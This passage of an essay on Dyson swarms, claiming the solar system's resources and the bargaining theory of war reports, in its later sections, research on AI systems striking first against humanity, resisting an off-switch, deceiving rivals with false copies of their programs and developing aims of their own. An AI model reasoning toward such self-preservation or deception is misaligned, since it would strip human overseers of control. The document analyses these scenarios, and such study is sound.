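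Heat on Mercury is a more serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves wonder how anyone would cool the planet's core, and thequantummilkman criticises this part of the plan in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. If the launch machinery turned a tenth of the launch energy into heat on the ground, and Mercury's surface stayed at 1,000 kelvin, cool enough for most rock to remain solid, the planet would take about 2,000 years to radiate that heat away. The robots could work faster by launching the rock while it was hot, so that it carried heat away, but then all their equipment would have to handle hot rock.

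Smaller bodies would be easier to keep cool. Half the asteroid belt's mass, spread over the same sphere, would make an iron layer nearly 0.004 millimetres thick. Armstrong and Sandberg think mirrors could be films about 0.001 millimetres thick on a stiffer frame, so a very light swarm might not require taking a planet apart.

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) recommends making the collectors on Mars, because Mars is easier to reach and land on and has more suitable surface conditions. However, sunlight is weaker there. The paper says a collector at Mars's distance would need 23 times the area of one at Mercury's, but the planets' average distances from the Sun give a figure of about 15.

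A finished swarm would also need constant upkeep. Project Dyson (2026) quotes a study by Lacki, who expects most unmaintained swarms to be destroyed within a few million years, which is less than a thousandth of the Sun's remaining life.

None of these estimates shows how soon AI could start such a project. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult it would be to build a Dyson swarm. It identifies only one public study that worked out a future technology in detail with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's work on solar power. It also notes that such studies can succeed, as when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did.

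### Rare materials

Industry could run out of particular elements long before it ran out of rock. Binder calculates that his solar design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, roughly five times present energy use, and would run short of tin at about ten times that level. Covering all of Earth's land with this design would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, more than three times the world's known resources.

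Such shortages can slow growth without ending it. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium. According to Forethought's interview with him, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

### Wants that can be satisfied and wants that can't

Whether the Sun's output is enough also depends on what its owners want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could create enough wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. If ten billion people each used a megawatt, more than 400 times today's average, they would need only about one part in 38 billion of the Sun's output. The solar system could easily supply that if they wanted nothing else.

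Economists would call a want like this satiable, because beyond some point more resources add nothing. But someone who wants as many happy people as possible, or as many digits of pi, could always use twice as much energy to get about twice as many. For some goals in between, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, so a millionaire gains as much from a second million as a billionaire does from a second billion.

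The table shows how much of each goal an owner could achieve with different shares of the Sun's output, where 100 percent is what the owner could achieve with all of it. For the goal in the middle row, zero is what the owner could achieve with today's energy use.

| Goal | A millionth of the Sun | Half the Sun | The whole Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A megawatt each for ten billion people | 100% | 100% | 100% |
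| Equal value from each doubling | 55% | 98% | 100% |
| Twice the value from twice the energy | 0.0001% | 50% | 100% |

Two owners with goals like those in the first two rows could split the Sun equally and lose almost nothing, but an owner with the last kind of goal would give up half of everything it wanted. It might also seek resources beyond the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch small self-copying probes towards every reachable galaxy.

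Most human wants for food, warmth and medicine seem possible to satisfy, but wants that depend on comparison with others may not be. If two families each want the larger estate, no amount of land will satisfy both. Security can work the same way. A faction that needs only a billionth of the Sun's output to live well may want half of it if its neighbour has the other half and might attack. In the Forethought interview, Binder argues that competition makes it hard for anyone to stick to slow growth. One faction with limitless aims, or even the suspicion of one, could therefore make modest factions expand too.

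### The value of waiting

A patient owner who waited a century to start collecting would lose only about one part in 50 million of the sunlight still to come, and none of the metal in asteroids. If research during that century made collectors and computers even 1 percent more useful, the gain would be half a million times the loss.

An owner who wants to do as many calculations as possible might also do better to store fuel for the distant future than to burn it now. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls in proportion to temperature, and the universe is slowly getting colder.

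But waiting makes sense only for an owner who expects to keep its share. If another faction could claim the asteroid or surround the Sun first, even an owner with no immediate use for either would have a reason to start building.

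## Whether the first to reach space takes everything

A faction that starts building in space a year before its rivals might end up with slightly more of the solar system than they do, or with nearly all of it. Even a small country could become immensely rich if each country's share matched the size of its economy, but if one faction took nearly everything, it would decide what everyone else received.

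### Dividing what nobody owns yet

In the Forethought essay that describes how a country could outgrow the rest of the world on Earth, Davidson also considers another way to get ahead, which is to claim resources that nobody owns yet, above all the sunlight that misses Earth. The Sun's output is so large that a country controlling all of it would have more than 99.9 percent of the world's resources, however little it owned on Earth. Davidson thinks this country could plausibly then secure everything beyond the solar system.

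A country with 60 percent of world output might still get only 60 percent of the solar system, because the rest of the world would be building there too. Other countries would also have a strong reason to resist a larger claim, since a country that took everything could then dominate them. But the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, or arriving first might give it an advantage that let it take more than 90 percent. Davidson calls this a key uncertainty and does not try to settle it.

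Even dividing space in proportion to current output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country that normally produces a quarter of the world's output reaches 90 percent during an AI boom. If nobody claims anything in space, other countries eventually copy its technology and its share of output falls back towards a quarter. If it claims 90 percent of the solar system while it is ahead, it keeps that territory even after the others catch up. The leader therefore has a reason to push for an early division, while followers who expect to catch up have a reason to delay it.

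If the Sun's output were divided in proportion to economic output, a country with a thousandth of the world's economy would get about 20 billion times as much energy as humanity uses now. But a country without rockets or robots can't collect that energy. If whoever builds in space keeps what they build on, such a country gets nothing unless a builder sells or gives it a stake.

### How far a head start goes

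Suppose two factions start with the same amount of industry, grow at the same pace and keep whatever they reach first. If one starts *d* doublings before the other, its share when nothing is left to claim is:

*2ᵈ / (2ᵈ + 1)*

The table gives the leader's share for a one-year head start and for a seven-month head start, which is about how far Chinese AI models have recently been behind American ones.

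| Industry doubles every | Seven months ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 60% | 67% |
| Six months | 69% | 80% |
| Three months | 83% | 94% |
| Month | 99.2% | 99.98% |

The answer to Davidson's question therefore depends largely on how fast industry grows and how long the lead lasts. By the same reasoning, a country that already has 60 percent of the world's industry needs a head start of about 2.6 doublings to finish with 90 percent. The calculation leaves out copying, trade and fighting, any of which could change the result.

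The follower in the bottom row, seven months late, still gets about 160 billion times today's human energy use. If the leader lets it keep that energy, its people can live in great comfort. The follower mainly loses safety and any say over what happens to the remaining resources.

Some writers on space policy divide the contest for long-run control into three stages. A faction could win on Earth with the best AI or with machines that copy themselves, in the solar system with a Dyson swarm, or in the galaxy by settling other stars first. One such account includes a guess that the first stage has about 70 percent of the weight in deciding the outcome and the second about 30 percent, leaving almost nothing for the third. The third gets so little because, on this account, a faction with the Sun's energy could launch faster probes than its rivals and stop them from launching theirs.

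One faction might gain a decisive lead on Earth before anyone expanded into space. Energy use could double about nine times before waste heat warmed the planet by 6°C. Well before then, a faction three doublings ahead of an otherwise equal rival would have 89 percent of their combined industry, and it could carry that advantage into space. But a small faction might overtake a large one by putting all its resources into collectors in space while the large one was still building on the ground.

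The three-stage account includes an estimate of the cost of starting late. Once a swarm powers its own growth, its collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five. If the first builder had spent $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. A faction with a tenth of its rival's resources could therefore gain an eightfold lead by starting four years earlier.

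The arithmetic is right, but $40 billion could be raised. Four American companies planned to spend sixteen times as much on AI in a single year. The estimate also implies that growth slows, from roughly tripling each year at first to less than doubling in the fifth. If growth continued at the fifth year's pace, a rival ten years late would need about $1.7 trillion, which only the largest economies could raise.

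These multiples come from the same kind of model that Armstrong and Sandberg used for taking Mercury apart, and they depend heavily on how long each collector takes to build. If the collecting area doubled every month, an 80-fold gap would open in just over six months. Nobody knows whether machines could multiply that fast. Fruit-fly populations can double in days, but Epoch AI calls this sometimes-cited comparison weak evidence about what AI could build.

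A faction could become dominant before finishing its swarm. A thousandth of a full swarm would collect about 2 million times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun, or 20 billion times as much as people use. (The three-stage account gives 700 million times "Earth's energy", which matches neither figure.) If the swarm grew a hundredfold in the last four years of a 31-year project, it would be a thousandth complete after about 25 years, and rivals who had waited until then would have six years to respond before it was finished.

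### Hiding a swarm and shading a rival

A head start would be more useful if nobody noticed it. An asteroid-mining company could build solar panels openly and say they were for running the mine. Thin collectors are hard to see from Earth when they are edge-on, and some asteroids spend long periods on the far side of the Sun. The writer who raised this possibility was only about 20 percent sure that anyone could manage it, and did not expect the secret to last. One reader replied that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet, and that developing it would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide.

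Waste heat makes secrecy harder still. A swarm with a billionth of the full collecting area would give off about three times as much heat as Earth, and infrared telescopes would almost certainly detect it. At that point the builder would still be 30 doublings from finishing, which would take two and a half years even if the swarm doubled every month. But a builder could hide the purpose of a mine more easily than the mine itself, so rivals might see the construction and still react too late.

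Collectors near the Sun can also block the light that others farther out depend on. The closer they are, the less material this takes. A complete layer at a quarter of Mercury's distance from the Sun needs only a sixteenth of the area of one at Mercury's distance. But sunlight there is sixteen times as strong as at Mercury, and would heat a plain black sheet to about 790°C, hot enough to melt aluminium. At a tenth of Mercury's distance, the sheet would reach about 1,400°C, not far below the melting point of iron. Builders could keep moving inwards until their equipment failed or cooling it was no longer worthwhile.

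Shading favors whoever has the most heat-resistant design, who may not be the first to build. A latecomer could shade a much larger swarm by placing a small one closer to the Sun. The owner of the larger swarm would probably treat this as an attack. Shading therefore makes it harder for several owners to share the Sun peacefully, but it does not reliably reward an early start.

### Whether rivals would leave a gap

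Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting as kokotajlod, agreed that a one-year gap would be decisive but argued that it would not occur, because any faction able to build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth and would start at once for fear of falling behind. He compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. He therefore thinks the growth of a faction's whole economy matters more than when it starts a swarm.

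His argument applies to factions that already have the technology. One faction could still develop it months before the others, and at monthly doubling even a seven-month lead is enough for a near-total victory. The argument also assumes that governments recognise what is at stake. A cautious government might spend a year on safety reviews or budget disputes, and rivals who understood Kokotajlo's point would put pressure on it to skip both.

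Distance could make a large lead hard to hold. Light takes more than four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune, so machines there would have to make many decisions on their own. Radiation would damage their electronics, and power is hard to send between planets. A faction could fill the solar system with its factories and still struggle to control them, particularly if the AI systems running them developed aims of their own. Distance matters less near the Sun, where most of the energy is and messages take minutes.

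### Blocking the way off Earth

A faction might also try to stop others from following it into space. Fin Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether debris in Earth orbit could block access to the rest of space. Some of that debris could accumulate by accident. Satellite collisions create fragments that cause further collisions, and past a certain density the process could sustain itself. Moorhouse thinks this would probably happen within ten years of an industrial explosion if nobody improved the methods for avoiding and removing debris and operators kept ignoring the rules.

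A severe chain of collisions in orbit would be very bad for satellites but would not trap people on Earth. A rocket bound for deep space crosses the crowded orbits in about eight minutes, whereas a satellite stays in them for years. Moorhouse estimates that debris would currently destroy about one such rocket in two million. He expects accidental debris to add little to the cost of leaving Earth, even after a severe chain of collisions.

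He is more worried about a faction spreading debris deliberately, but still thinks it is a poor way to keep others out. Shielding rockets improves their chances of getting through far more cheaply than launching extra ones. The debris would fall back to Earth over time, so the faction would have to keep replacing it. Other countries would probably see the preparations, and they could sabotage the launch sites or send their own spacecraft before the route closed. The faction would also destroy satellites it used itself.

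Using debris to block launches also makes little strategic sense, because it would probably unite the rest of the world against the faction responsible. A faction strong enough to defeat everyone else could take control of Earth without the debris. Moorhouse did not study other ways of preventing launches, and he warns that some might work much better. He also points out that a faction could take most of the solar system without blocking anyone, by growing faster than the others.

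### Racing without fighting

Factions that never attack each other may still waste much of what they are competing for. A single owner of the solar system could take its time converting matter into machines. Several uncoordinated owners would each have a reason to do it quickly, even if all of them would prefer to go slowly, because whoever has more machines and computers gains an advantage over the rest.

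Some people expect this pressure to extend to the Sun, and one forecast has AI turning at least half of it into machines and fuel within 10,000 years. That date is hard to believe, because lifting all of the Sun's material out of its own gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 20 million years. Doing it in 10,000 years would require a power source about 2,000 times as strong as the Sun, or perhaps 1,000 times, since some of the energy is already in the Sun as heat. The argument about competition doesn't depend on the date, however. Most people would probably vote to keep the Sun, but in an uncoordinated race, a vote in one country would not restrain the others.

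Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out where such a race might lead among the stars. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an unsettled star system, so the first to arrive owns it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches small craft, which he calls seeds, towards new systems. Colonies also differ in what they want, and nobody can make them all behave alike. The average number of new colonies that each one founds is:

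*G = R / (C × A)*

Here *R* is the resources the colony can use, *C* is the resources each seed takes, and *A* is how many seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. If a colony has a million units of resources, each seed takes 1,000 and one in 100 survives, it launches 1,000 seeds and founds ten colonies.

A colony with enough resources to found ten others could use some of them to expand faster. It could launch earlier, before it has finished growing, or send faster seeds, which take more resources and fail more often. Colonies that do so pull ahead of those that don't, and their descendants face the same choice. At the front of the expansion, this continues until each colony founds only one other on average, because the resources that could have founded more are used for speed.

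In an extreme example from Hanson, only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the trip. If a tougher design halves the danger at every point of the journey, the chance of survival becomes the square root of what it was, or one in a million. Settlers would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into each tougher seed. Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched, because settlers use up whatever supports fast growth and abandon the rest.

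Ten years later, Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, described the lives of such settlers, who spend little on luxuries and do not care what happens to a star system after their seeds have left. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants well, so he was exploring a possibility more than making a forecast. He also argued that a central government could prevent the race while industry near Earth is growing quickly, because richer and more advanced expeditions can overtake settlers who break the rules. Once growth slows, settlers with a long enough start can no longer be caught.

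Sandberg (2018) doubts in *Space races* that settlement has to be so wasteful. If probes can fly straight to distant galaxies, there are only a few generations of colonies, so competition has little time to select for the most reckless settlers. The probes also need little energy compared with the resources they reach, so settlers who wanted comfortable lives could keep pace with the most single-minded racers and still have nearly all of those resources left to enjoy.

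Sandberg also shows that the first to leave can lose. In one of his examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources sends a probe to a target 200 light-years away at 83 percent of the speed of light, and it arrives after 240 years. A poorer group's probe can reach only 55 percent of the speed of light and would take 361 years. But if the poorer group first spends some years settling nearby systems and collecting their energy, its probe can arrive after 214 years, including the time spent collecting. It must spend between 7 and 40 years on this to beat the richer group. The richer group could have done the same, and Sandberg finds that between equally advanced groups, the one with the most resources wins unless something takes it by surprise. The weaker group's best chance may therefore be to launch early and in secret.

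He worries that a loss of coordination will lead to waste. Using resources now could yield 10³⁰ times less than saving them for the much colder far future, but groups that fear losing their share to a rival may use it early anyway. Nobody can enforce an agreement on settlers who have travelled out of reach, so any rules would have to be in place before they left.

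## Why groups fight when a deal would leave both better off

A race to claim the solar system would waste some of its resources, and a war over it would waste more. Two factions that expect to fight could agree to divide the resources roughly as the war would, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. So greed, weapons and the lack of a court that could stop them are not enough to explain why they would go to war.

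### The deals that beat a war

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which treats war as a lottery that both sides lose something by entering. Suppose factions A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 from the fighting itself. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70, and B the rest, therefore leaves both better off than war.

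Economists and political scientists call this set of divisions the bargaining range. It includes every deal that gives A a share of the prize between *p − a* and *p + b*, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *a* and *b* are A's and B's costs of fighting, measured as shares of the prize. The width of the range is the total cost of the war, *a + b*, so the range exists whenever fighting costs anything.

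This argument rules out many familiar explanations of war. A high chance of victory doesn't explain a war, because a faction with a 90 percent chance of winning can demand 85 percent of the disputed resources without fighting, and its rival does better to accept. The lack of a world government explains why nobody stops two factions from fighting, but not why they choose to fight when a settlement would leave both better off.

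The calculation assumes that each side values an even chance of everything as highly as a certain half. This might be true of a faction that wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible, but most governments would much prefer the certain half, which widens the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war. Smaller losses from war would narrow that range. If robots did the fighting and each side's losses fell to 2, both sides would prefer a division to war only if it gave A between 58 and 62, and a small misjudgement could lead to an offer outside those limits.

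### What each side hides

Suppose A and B are disputing resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and B thinks the chances are even, A will hold out for at least 70 and B for at least 40. Those demands add up to 110, which is more than there is to divide. In this example, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 percent.

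Two groups could compare their evidence and agree on each side's odds of winning, but each has reasons to hide what it knows. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his forces had a 50 percent chance of winning if they attacked immediately. As Fearon explains, the Japanese knew how much their army had improved and had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses. The Russians would not have believed Japanese boasts about the army, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

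War can also start when both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A thinks there is a three in four chance that war would cost B 30, and a one in four chance that it would cost B only 10. B will concede 70 in either case, but 90 only if war would cost it 30. A can therefore get 70 for certain by demanding 70. If it demands 90, it has a three in four chance of getting 90 and a one in four chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 80. A therefore demands 90, despite the one in four risk of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say the same if they were high.

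Hidden information is a weaker explanation for wars that last for years, since each side soon learns how strong the other is. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) adds that more information sometimes makes war more likely. For most of the 1930s, Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims and kept making concessions. It decided to fight as those aims became clearer.

A third possible cause is a prize that the two sides cannot divide. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 began with a quarrel over which prince should become king of Spain, and only one could take the throne. Fearon thinks such cases are rare, because rivals can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. They can also draw lots. A lottery that gave A the prize 60 percent of the time would leave each side 10 better off on average than a war with the same odds. Powell points out that the loser might then refuse to hand over the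 prize, so the real obstacle is that neither side can commit to accepting the result.

Sunlight and metal are easy to divide, but the orbits closest to the Sun may be harder to share because whoever holds them can shade everyone farther out.

### A growing prize and a rising rival

A deal can also fail because one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other and neither wants to fight.

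Suppose groups A and B are competing for one prize today and another tomorrow. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, but would have a 90 percent chance tomorrow. A war today settles who gets both prizes, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If they keep the peace today, A can fight tomorrow and expect 90 percent of tomorrow's prize, minus 10, so it will accept no less than that in a deal. The most A can credibly offer B today is therefore all of today's prize and the rest of tomorrow's.

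| | Tomorrow's prize is 100 | Tomorrow's prize is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most B can get of today's prize | 100 | 100 |
| Most B can get of tomorrow's prize | 20 | 1,010 |
| **Most B can get in peace** | **120** | **1,110** |
| **What B can expect from war today** | **70** | **4,030** |

In the first case, A can prevent a war by giving B enough of today's prize. In the second, even giving B all of today's prize would be far too little, so B attacks although it will probably lose. Future abundance can therefore cause a war that would not otherwise have happened. Tomorrow's prize doesn't have to be enormous for this to happen. With these odds and costs, B attacks once that prize is worth more than about 267. An economy that doubled every month would grow by that much in six weeks.

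Both would still prefer a 10,100 total split so that B gets 4,040 and A gets the rest, because each would expect 10 more than from war. A would sign that treaty today, but tomorrow it could expect 8,990 from fighting, so it would demand new terms and B would have to accept them. B attacks because it fears that later settlement, even if it is sure that A will never invade. According to Powell's general rule, peace breaks down when the amount one side can secure by force rises by more than the two sides save by not fighting. Here A's amount rises by 2,940, from 6,050 to 8,990, and peace saves only 20.

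The result depends heavily on the war's cost. If a war destroyed a fixed share of both prizes instead of costing 10, B would keep the peace in the second case if that share was more than about 23 percent. A war on Earth would not damage the Sun or the asteroids, but it might ruin both sides' industry and leave the solar system to someone else.

What B wants also matters. A country that wanted only a comfortable life might be content with 1,110, which is eleven times the total available to divide today. But A leaves B that much only because A might lose a war and would suffer losses in fighting one. If A could win with certainty and without losses, B's share of tomorrow's prize would depend on A's goodwill.

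Some deals themselves shift the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some small islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war, though both governments had wanted to avoid it. Concessions in space could be even riskier, because a faction that gives up a mining site on Mercury also hands over machines that can build more machines, and its rival might use them to take the next site.

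Powell describes a separate cause of war, in which a country attacks because permanently guarding against a rival would take more resources than trying to eliminate it. If A had to spend 1 a year to deter B, it would spend more in 11 years than the 10 it would lose in a war. Factions that expect to share the Sun for billions of years would need a way of guarding against each other that uses very few resources each year.

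### States before one gains a large lead

A state that expects a rival to develop superintelligence first is in B's position. Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's argument to this case and finds that both main causes of war are present. Rivals can estimate the size of each other's data centres from satellite images, as Epoch AI did for the Inner Mongolian site, but they can't see which programs are running there. They know even less when companies keep their best models for internal use, though spies can reduce this uncertainty.

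Delaney is more worried about commitment. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then make it keep its earlier promises. He thinks other countries might gladly accept a rival's superintelligence if they could be sure of sharing in the wealth and keeping their sovereignty. Without that assurance, they might attack first.

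One reader who had studied the question put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent, because disabling every nuclear weapon that could be used to retaliate would be hard even with superintelligence. But in the worked example, a 10 percent chance is enough to cause a war. Suppose tomorrow's prize is worth 10,000, and A's lead will either guarantee its victory or leave its chance of winning at 60 percent.

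| Chance that the lead is decisive | Most B can expect in peace | What B can expect from war today |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,110 | 4,030 |
| 10% | 3,710 | 4,030 |
| 1% | 4,070 | 4,030 |

These figures assume that war does only 10 of damage to each side. With a 10 percent chance of a decisive lead, B could accept peace if the damage to each side were at least 170, and with a 50 percent chance, at least 970. Both figures exceed the value of everything the two sides could divide today, but a nuclear war could kill most of a country's people, and few governments would accept that for a better chance of getting the asteroids. War is more likely if leaders think they can stop a rival with little damage to themselves, for example by sabotaging its data centres, and misjudge how it will respond.

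Another reader doubted that governments would feel threatened in time. AI reaches most people as a useful commercial product, and its military uses may spread as gradually as those of computers did. This would make an early war less likely, and a state might notice the danger it faced only after its chance of winning had fallen.

Delaney suggests several ways to make promises more believable. Better lie detectors might show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty, though an honest leader could still lose office or change their mind. A country might build its AI to refuse to help disempower other nations, but its rivals would need to check that the AI would really refuse and that nobody could remove this restriction. More openness about AI capabilities should generally help, although a country that learned it was further behind than it thought might become more willing to attack.

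### Humans facing AI

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2024) applies the same model to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with ours. Goldstein thinks that if the AIs were vastly stronger, bargaining would have little to do with the outcome, just as it has little to do with whether people step on ants.

He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. An AI's exam scores don't show how likely it is to win a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. Developers understand little of how their systems reach decisions. Humans may also be too confident. Anyone who thinks of AI as just a tool will put humanity's chance of winning near 100 percent and see no reason to bargain.

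Shifting power is the harder problem. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. Humanity would therefore have the same reason as B to attack early, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. A compromise might not help if the dispute was about power itself, because the compromise could itself shift power. Letting an AI improve itself a little would make it a little stronger, and accepting an off-switch would make it much weaker.

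Goldstein also worries about how far such a war would spread. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by keeping to obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities, so neither side would have an obvious limit to offer. In his example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. But a side that holds back gets nothing if the other wages total war, so both may choose total war out of fear.

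He proposes giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. He also proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and letting AIs take part in democratic politics. Limiting capability growth deals most directly with the shift in power. But human states would first have to agree on the limit, and a state that feared falling behind another might refuse.

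### How very capable factions could keep the peace

Advanced AIs might be able to make promises that humans can't. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, by Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes several ways they could do this. For example, two AIs could each make a copy of itself and let the copies inspect each other, and the copies would report back only what the AIs needed for a deal. Japan could have used such a method in 1904 to prove its strength without revealing its plan of attack.

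The AIs could solve the problem of shifting power by building a successor whose only goal was to carry out their treaty. In the worked example, A would hand its forces over to this successor today. Tomorrow the successor would still give B its 4,040, even though A could have taken more. Two AIs might also merge into a single system that pursued both sets of goals, giving more weight to the stronger side's, so that neither had a separate army with which to break the deal.

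People who discuss such mergers disagree about whether an AI could prove what it wants. It might show its rival a false copy of its program. The two could avoid this problem by building the successor together from the beginning, with each checking every step. They would also have to hand over nearly all their weapons and factories to the successor, and each would need to know that the other had not hidden a reserve. Checking for hidden reserves would be easier on Earth than across a solar system full of mines.

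Governments run by people could not do this fully, because nobody can copy a human leader and inspect the copy. These governments could put an AI in charge of enforcing a treaty, but only if they trusted it with more force than any of them kept for itself.

### Why they might fight anyway

Clifton thinks that some causes of conflict would remain even for very capable AIs. Early on, an AI might need months to redesign itself so that others could inspect it, and a rival that skipped this step might pull ahead. AIs may also become able to start a devastating war before they can build trustworthy successors. The methods for keeping the peace could therefore arrive too late for the period when power is shifting fastest. Some factions may also be too complicated to inspect, if the only way to learn how they would act is to run simulations that take a lot of computing power.

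Both sides may also commit themselves too soon. In the first example, any share for A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than war. Suppose A irrevocably programs itself to fight if it is offered less than 68, hoping to force B to give way. B, unaware of this, programs itself to fight unless A accepts 52 or less. Either demand would have been reasonable on its own, but together they guarantee a war. Being better at making binding promises does not help here and may make things worse. Clifton suggests that AIs could add a fallback in advance, such as a second round of bargaining that begins if their first commitments clash.

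The third exception occurs when a faction wants to harm its rival. Suppose each side values a loss of 1 to the other as much as a gain of 0.5 to itself. The bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. If each side values the other's loss as highly as its own gain, 60 is the only share that both find at least as good as war. If they are any more spiteful, no deal is possible.

Clifton thinks AIs are unlikely to care only about harming others. But milder spite could develop in training if developers kept whichever AI scored highest relative to its opponents, since an AI can improve its relative score by lowering theirs. Developers could avoid this kind of training. Spite matters most in combination with other causes of conflict, because it narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. A smaller mistake about the odds of winning can then prevent a deal.

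### Attack and defence in space

A peaceful division is hard to keep if whoever strikes first gains a large advantage. Suppose group A would win 75 percent of the time if it attacked first, but only 45 percent if group B did. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10, A can expect 65 from attacking first and B can expect 45 from doing so. No division of 100 gives both of them that much, so at least one has a reason to attack. If defenders had the advantage instead, so that A won 45 percent of the time when it attacked and 75 percent when B did, neither would gain by attacking under any division that gave A between 35 and 85.

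The speed of an attack matters too. In a model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first powerful AI defeats the second if it can prepare an attack before the second exists and has prepared a defence. If an attack takes about 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the second AI is 60 days behind, the first almost always wins. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and the second AI is only 15 days behind, both almost always survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would probably be safer with several such AIs than with one, unless the AIs fought constantly. People could then die as bystanders, which Christiano also feared.

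Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, even in Earth orbit today. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that new military technology favours attackers and makes conflict more likely. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that it is a mistake to believe attackers have the advantage, and that this belief drives countries into an arms race. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance towards defence.

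There is much less research on war farther out in space, and its conclusions are also mixed. Branwen (2009) argues in *Colder Wars* that space favours surprise attacks because an attacker can send an asteroid from any direction, nobody can build fortifications against it, and the victim may not know whom to strike back at.

Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, reaches the opposite conclusion for civilisations that each control a galaxy. A laser fired from the Andromeda galaxy at the Milky Way would rely on information about five million years out of date by the time it arrived, so it could hit stars but not homes that moved at random. Missiles could steer towards moving targets, but defenders would see them coming and need only push them slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down on arrival, making it very easy to see. Millidge, who is not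 a physicist, makes exceptions for attackers motivated by hatred and for young civilisations that have not prepared.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a critique of Millidge's essay, finds errors in several steps but argues that its main conclusion may still hold. One error is the size of the laser. Millidge suggests building it thousands of kilometres wide, but over 2.5 million light years, an infrared beam from a mirror 5,000 kilometres wide would spread to nearly 5 million kilometres. Focusing the beam on a target 300 kilometres wide would require mirrors stretching more than halfway from Earth to the Sun, though a civilisation with a whole galaxy's resources might manage that.

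The argument does not easily apply to the solar system, where distances are far shorter. Two collectors on nearly opposite sides of the Sun, at Mercury's distance, are about six light-minutes apart. Light takes 13 minutes to travel there and back. In that time, a collector accelerating at a thousandth of Earth's gravity would move only 3 kilometres, so one much wider than that could not get out of the way. A mirror one kilometre wide could focus infrared light on a spot about 120 metres across at that distance. A swarm designed to beam power to Mercury might already have mirrors like this. In a discussion of Millidge's essay, Wiblin also counts a civilisation living around one star among the most vulnerable.

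Slower weapons would give defenders more time. A missile travelling at 100 kilometres a second would take 17 days to cover the distance from Earth to the Sun. One participant in a debate over *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* argued that such long travel times remove the advantage of attacking first between planets. Lasers would give no warning, but the rival's surviving collectors could fire back. An attacker would therefore have to destroy most of the collectors at once, and nobody has shown whether that is possible.

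Strong defences would make peace easier once factions had settled in space, but they could make war more likely beforehand. Wiblin expects whoever settles a galaxy first to keep it. If the same were true of the solar system, a faction that settled too late could never recover its share, so it would have more reason to fight while everyone was still on Earth. Strong defences could also help the factions reach a deal. A could let B occupy and fortify its part of the solar system while B is still strong, so that B would not have to rely on A's promise. If attackers had the advantage, B would still depend on A keeping its promise.

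## What past resource wars show

Theories of bargaining explain how two sides can come to fight over a resource, but not how often they do. Most of the historical evidence concerns oil. Oil deposits, like land and ore deposits, can't be moved somewhere safer. Countries have often clashed near oilfields, but they have rarely started a major war mainly to get oil.

### Oil near borders

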